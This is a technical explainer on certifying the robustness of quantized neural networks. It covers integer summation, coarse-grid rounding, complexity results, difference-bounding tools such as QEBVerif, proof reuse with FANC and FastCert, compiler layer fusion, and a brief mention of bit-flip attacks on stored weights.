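Other properties can change without a visible loss of accuracy. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores and computed how far its prediction could change if only the student's gender changed. The largest change was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 at 6 bits, although the average prediction error was about the same at both.

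### When integer sums agree

Integer addition is exact if the running total never exceeds the format's range, so adding the numbers in any order gives the same result. The product of a signed 8-bit weight and an unsigned 8-bit input is at most 32,640 in magnitude. A 16-bit total can overflow after two such products, but a 32-bit total can hold more than 65,000, far more than the 784 that each neuron sums in the first layer of a dense MNIST network.

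If an integer total overflows and wraps around to the other end of its range, the result may be wrong, but it is the same for every order of addition. If the total saturates instead, the order can change the result. With an upper limit of 127, 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27 from left to right, because the first sum saturates, but 100 if the subtraction comes before the second addition.

When integer sums don't overflow, a verifier and a program can add in different orders and still compute exactly the same function. Giacobbe and colleagues used this to speed up their proofs. A program usually adds products to a running total one at a time, but they gave the solver a balanced tree that repeatedly splits the sum in half. At 6 bits, this reduced the median time per image from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes. In floating point, the same rearrangement could have changed the network's output.

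The verifier still has to use the same rounding rule between layers as the program, and the same scales and saturation limits. Giacobbe and colleagues drop the fraction, while QEBVerif rounds to the nearest whole number, so 2.7 becomes 2 under the first rule and 3 under the second. If the rounding rule, scales and limits all match, execution agreement holds without any allowance for rounding, and a positive margin is enough.

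### Rounding to a coarse grid

Jia and Rinard propose a way to get the same agreement from inexact hardware. They require every activation to be a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, so each exact sum of products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If no implementation's error exceeds E, and s₀s₁ is greater than 2E, then rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ always gives the exact sum.

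For example, if activations are multiples of 1/16 and weights are multiples of 1/8, then sums are multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078. Suppose E is 0.001 and the exact sum is 37/128, or 0.2891. If one program computes 0.2897 and another computes 0.2883, both round to 37/128. The network must then round its activations back to multiples of 1/16 before the next layer, but all implementations do this from the same number.

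On a grid this coarse, an ordinary float32 sum is already exact as long as its running total stays below 131,072. The extra rounding helps with methods such as Winograd convolution, whose intermediate results can fall between grid points. It still needs a proved error bound E, which can be very loose but must hold for each layer's largest possible values.

In binarized networks, the extreme case of quantization, each weight and activation has only two possible values. If these are −1 and 1, a sum of 784 products is a whole number between −784 and 784, which float32 stores exactly. Solvers for Boolean logic can verify such networks without rounding, so both the network's arithmetic and the proof can be exact. However, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, note that binarized networks are not very common in practice.

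### The cost of bit-exact proofs

Verifying a real-valued ReLU network against linear conditions is NP-complete. Henzinger and colleagues prove that verifying an integer network exactly is PSPACE-hard if the property may use bitwise logic on the outputs. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. The best known upper bound for the integer problem is nondeterministic exponential time, which is higher than PSPACE.

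The proof relies on writing each network's bit-width as a binary number in the problem input, so a short description can specify numbers with exponentially many bits. An 8-bit network contains no such numbers, and running it once is enough to check a proposed counterexample, so deciding whether one exists is in NP. The properties in the proof are also more general than ordinary robustness. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an 8-bit classifier is harder to certify than a real-valued one.

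Verifying integer networks has been harder in practice. Linear programming handles a ReLU well because the function has only two straight pieces, whereas a rounded activation has a step for every possible output. Verification time also rises with precision, and for Giacobbe and colleagues' 890-neuron classifier the median per image went from 3 hours 41 minutes at 8 bits to almost 9 hours at 10. On a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, they proved 99 percent of the tested images robust at 6 bits, but every attempt at 7 bits or more ran out of time.

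Henzinger and colleagues sped up the search by first computing an interval for each neuron's value. The interval often shows that a neuron can't saturate or can't fall below zero, so the solver can skip that case. They tested a 6-bit network with 52,650 parameters and the same layer sizes as the 890-neuron classifier.

| L∞ radius in pixel levels | MNIST images settled, earlier encoding | MNIST images settled, new method |
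|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% |

The tests of the integer-programming tool QVIP used similarly small networks. All of these are tiny by the standards of deployed image classifiers.

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem, since after a conversion the team only has to repeat the vote with the integer network.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

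A team with a certificate for the real-valued network can try to extend it to the integer network. To do this, the team needs a bound on how much the conversion can change each score, valid for every input in the ball that the integer network can receive.

Suppose a verifier has proved a margin of at least 0.5 throughout the ball, and the conversion moves each score by less than 0.25. At the worst point, the original scores might be 1.90 for the winner and 1.40 for its closest competitor. In the integer network, the winner's score stays above 1.65 and the competitor's below it, so the predicted class does not change. With shifts of exactly 0.25, the two scores could tie.

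The same condition applied earlier to floating-point deviation bounds, but 8-bit errors are much larger and need a larger margin. The bound has to cover all the scores. If the winner's score changes by less than 0.25 but the competitor's can rise by 0.60 to 2.00, the competitor could win.

QEBVerif computes such bounds by tracking the difference between the two networks from layer to layer. Finding a range for each network's score and subtracting the ranges can give a looser bound, because it ignores how closely the scores match. If one score ranges from 1.0 to 3.0 and the other is always 0.1 higher, subtraction only limits the difference to between −1.9 and 2.1. If the bound from layer-by-layer tracking is too loose, QEBVerif passes both networks to a mixed-integer solver.

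On an 8-bit version of an ACAS Xu network, difference tracking proved 24 of 25 proposed bounds when inputs could move by three levels, while subtraction proved none. When inputs could move by 26 levels, difference tracking proved only five. On MNIST, at 8 bits and a radius of three levels, it proved 136 of 150 bounds for the smallest network and 27 for the largest, which had 4,890 neurons and about four million parameters. On networks of up to 1,818 neurons, the full method with the solver settled 88.59 percent of all tasks within an hour each, compared with 60.19 percent for difference tracking alone.

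These results would let fewer certificates carry over than the percentages suggest. The MNIST tests checked whether a score moved by less than 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8, and even a bound of 1 requires an original margin of 2, four times the margin in the example above. The classification tests also bounded only the predicted class's score, although Zhang and colleagues define the error bound for all scores. The method is sound in exact arithmetic, but the tool uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, so its own rounding could invalidate a bound.

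### Reusing parts of a proof

Another approach is to verify the converted network again with less work. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) does this with templates. A template is a region of values at a middle layer for which the remaining layers always give the required class. Once a verifier has established a template, it can stop at that layer for any input region whose values there all fall inside the template.

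In the paper's example, the first input lies between 0 and 0.1, the second between 0.3 and 0.4, and a neuron computes five times their sum, which lies between 1.5 and 2.5. If a conversion changed the first weight from 5 to 6, the upper end would rise to 2.6. A template that allows values from 1 to 3 would contain both ranges. But the conversion also changes the later layers, so the tool, FANC, first has to adjust the template and check that it still guarantees the class in the new network.

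Ugare and colleagues tested this reuse on networks converted to float16, int16 and int8. The verifier, DeepZ, ran up to 4.1 times as fast, with a median speedup of 1.55 times, and proved as many properties as before. The researchers describe quantization as reducing the precision of the weights. A proof for a network quantized this way doesn't cover hardware that also rounds the activations.

Later gains have been modest. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) presents FastCert, which automatically chooses the layers and the number of templates, and uses none if they are unlikely to help. FastCert was on average 1.3 times as fast as an earlier reuse method, and 1.13 times as fast in settings where templates already worked well. The largest reported speed-ups over verification without templates were 2.10 times on MNIST and 1.86 times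 on CIFAR-10. Reuse speeds up repeated verification, but it doesn't make it practical to verify much larger networks.

### Compilers and fused layers

A compiler can change a network after its last conversion. It often fuses a normalization layer with the convolution before it by multiplying the two sets of weights in advance. In exact arithmetic the result is the same, but the compiler rounds the new weights, so the stored network represents a slightly different f. Other optimizations change only the arithmetic, not f, such as switching to Winograd convolution or to the 16-bit format bfloat16, whose unit roundoff of 2^-8 is 65,536 times that of float32. Such a switch can invalidate a floating-point proof, so Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

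Fusion can also change an integer network's output by removing a rounding step. Suppose two layers each produce 2.4, in units of the output scale, and the program adds them. If it rounds each value first, the sum is 4. A fused version that adds before rounding gets 4.8 and returns 5. Both versions are deterministic and neither depends on the order of addition, but a bit-exact proof for one doesn't apply to the other.

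Memory faults or deliberate attacks can change stored weights after deployment. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this threat. Flipping the highest bit of a signed 8-bit weight changes its code by 128, half the available range, so a certificate for the original weights may no longer hold.
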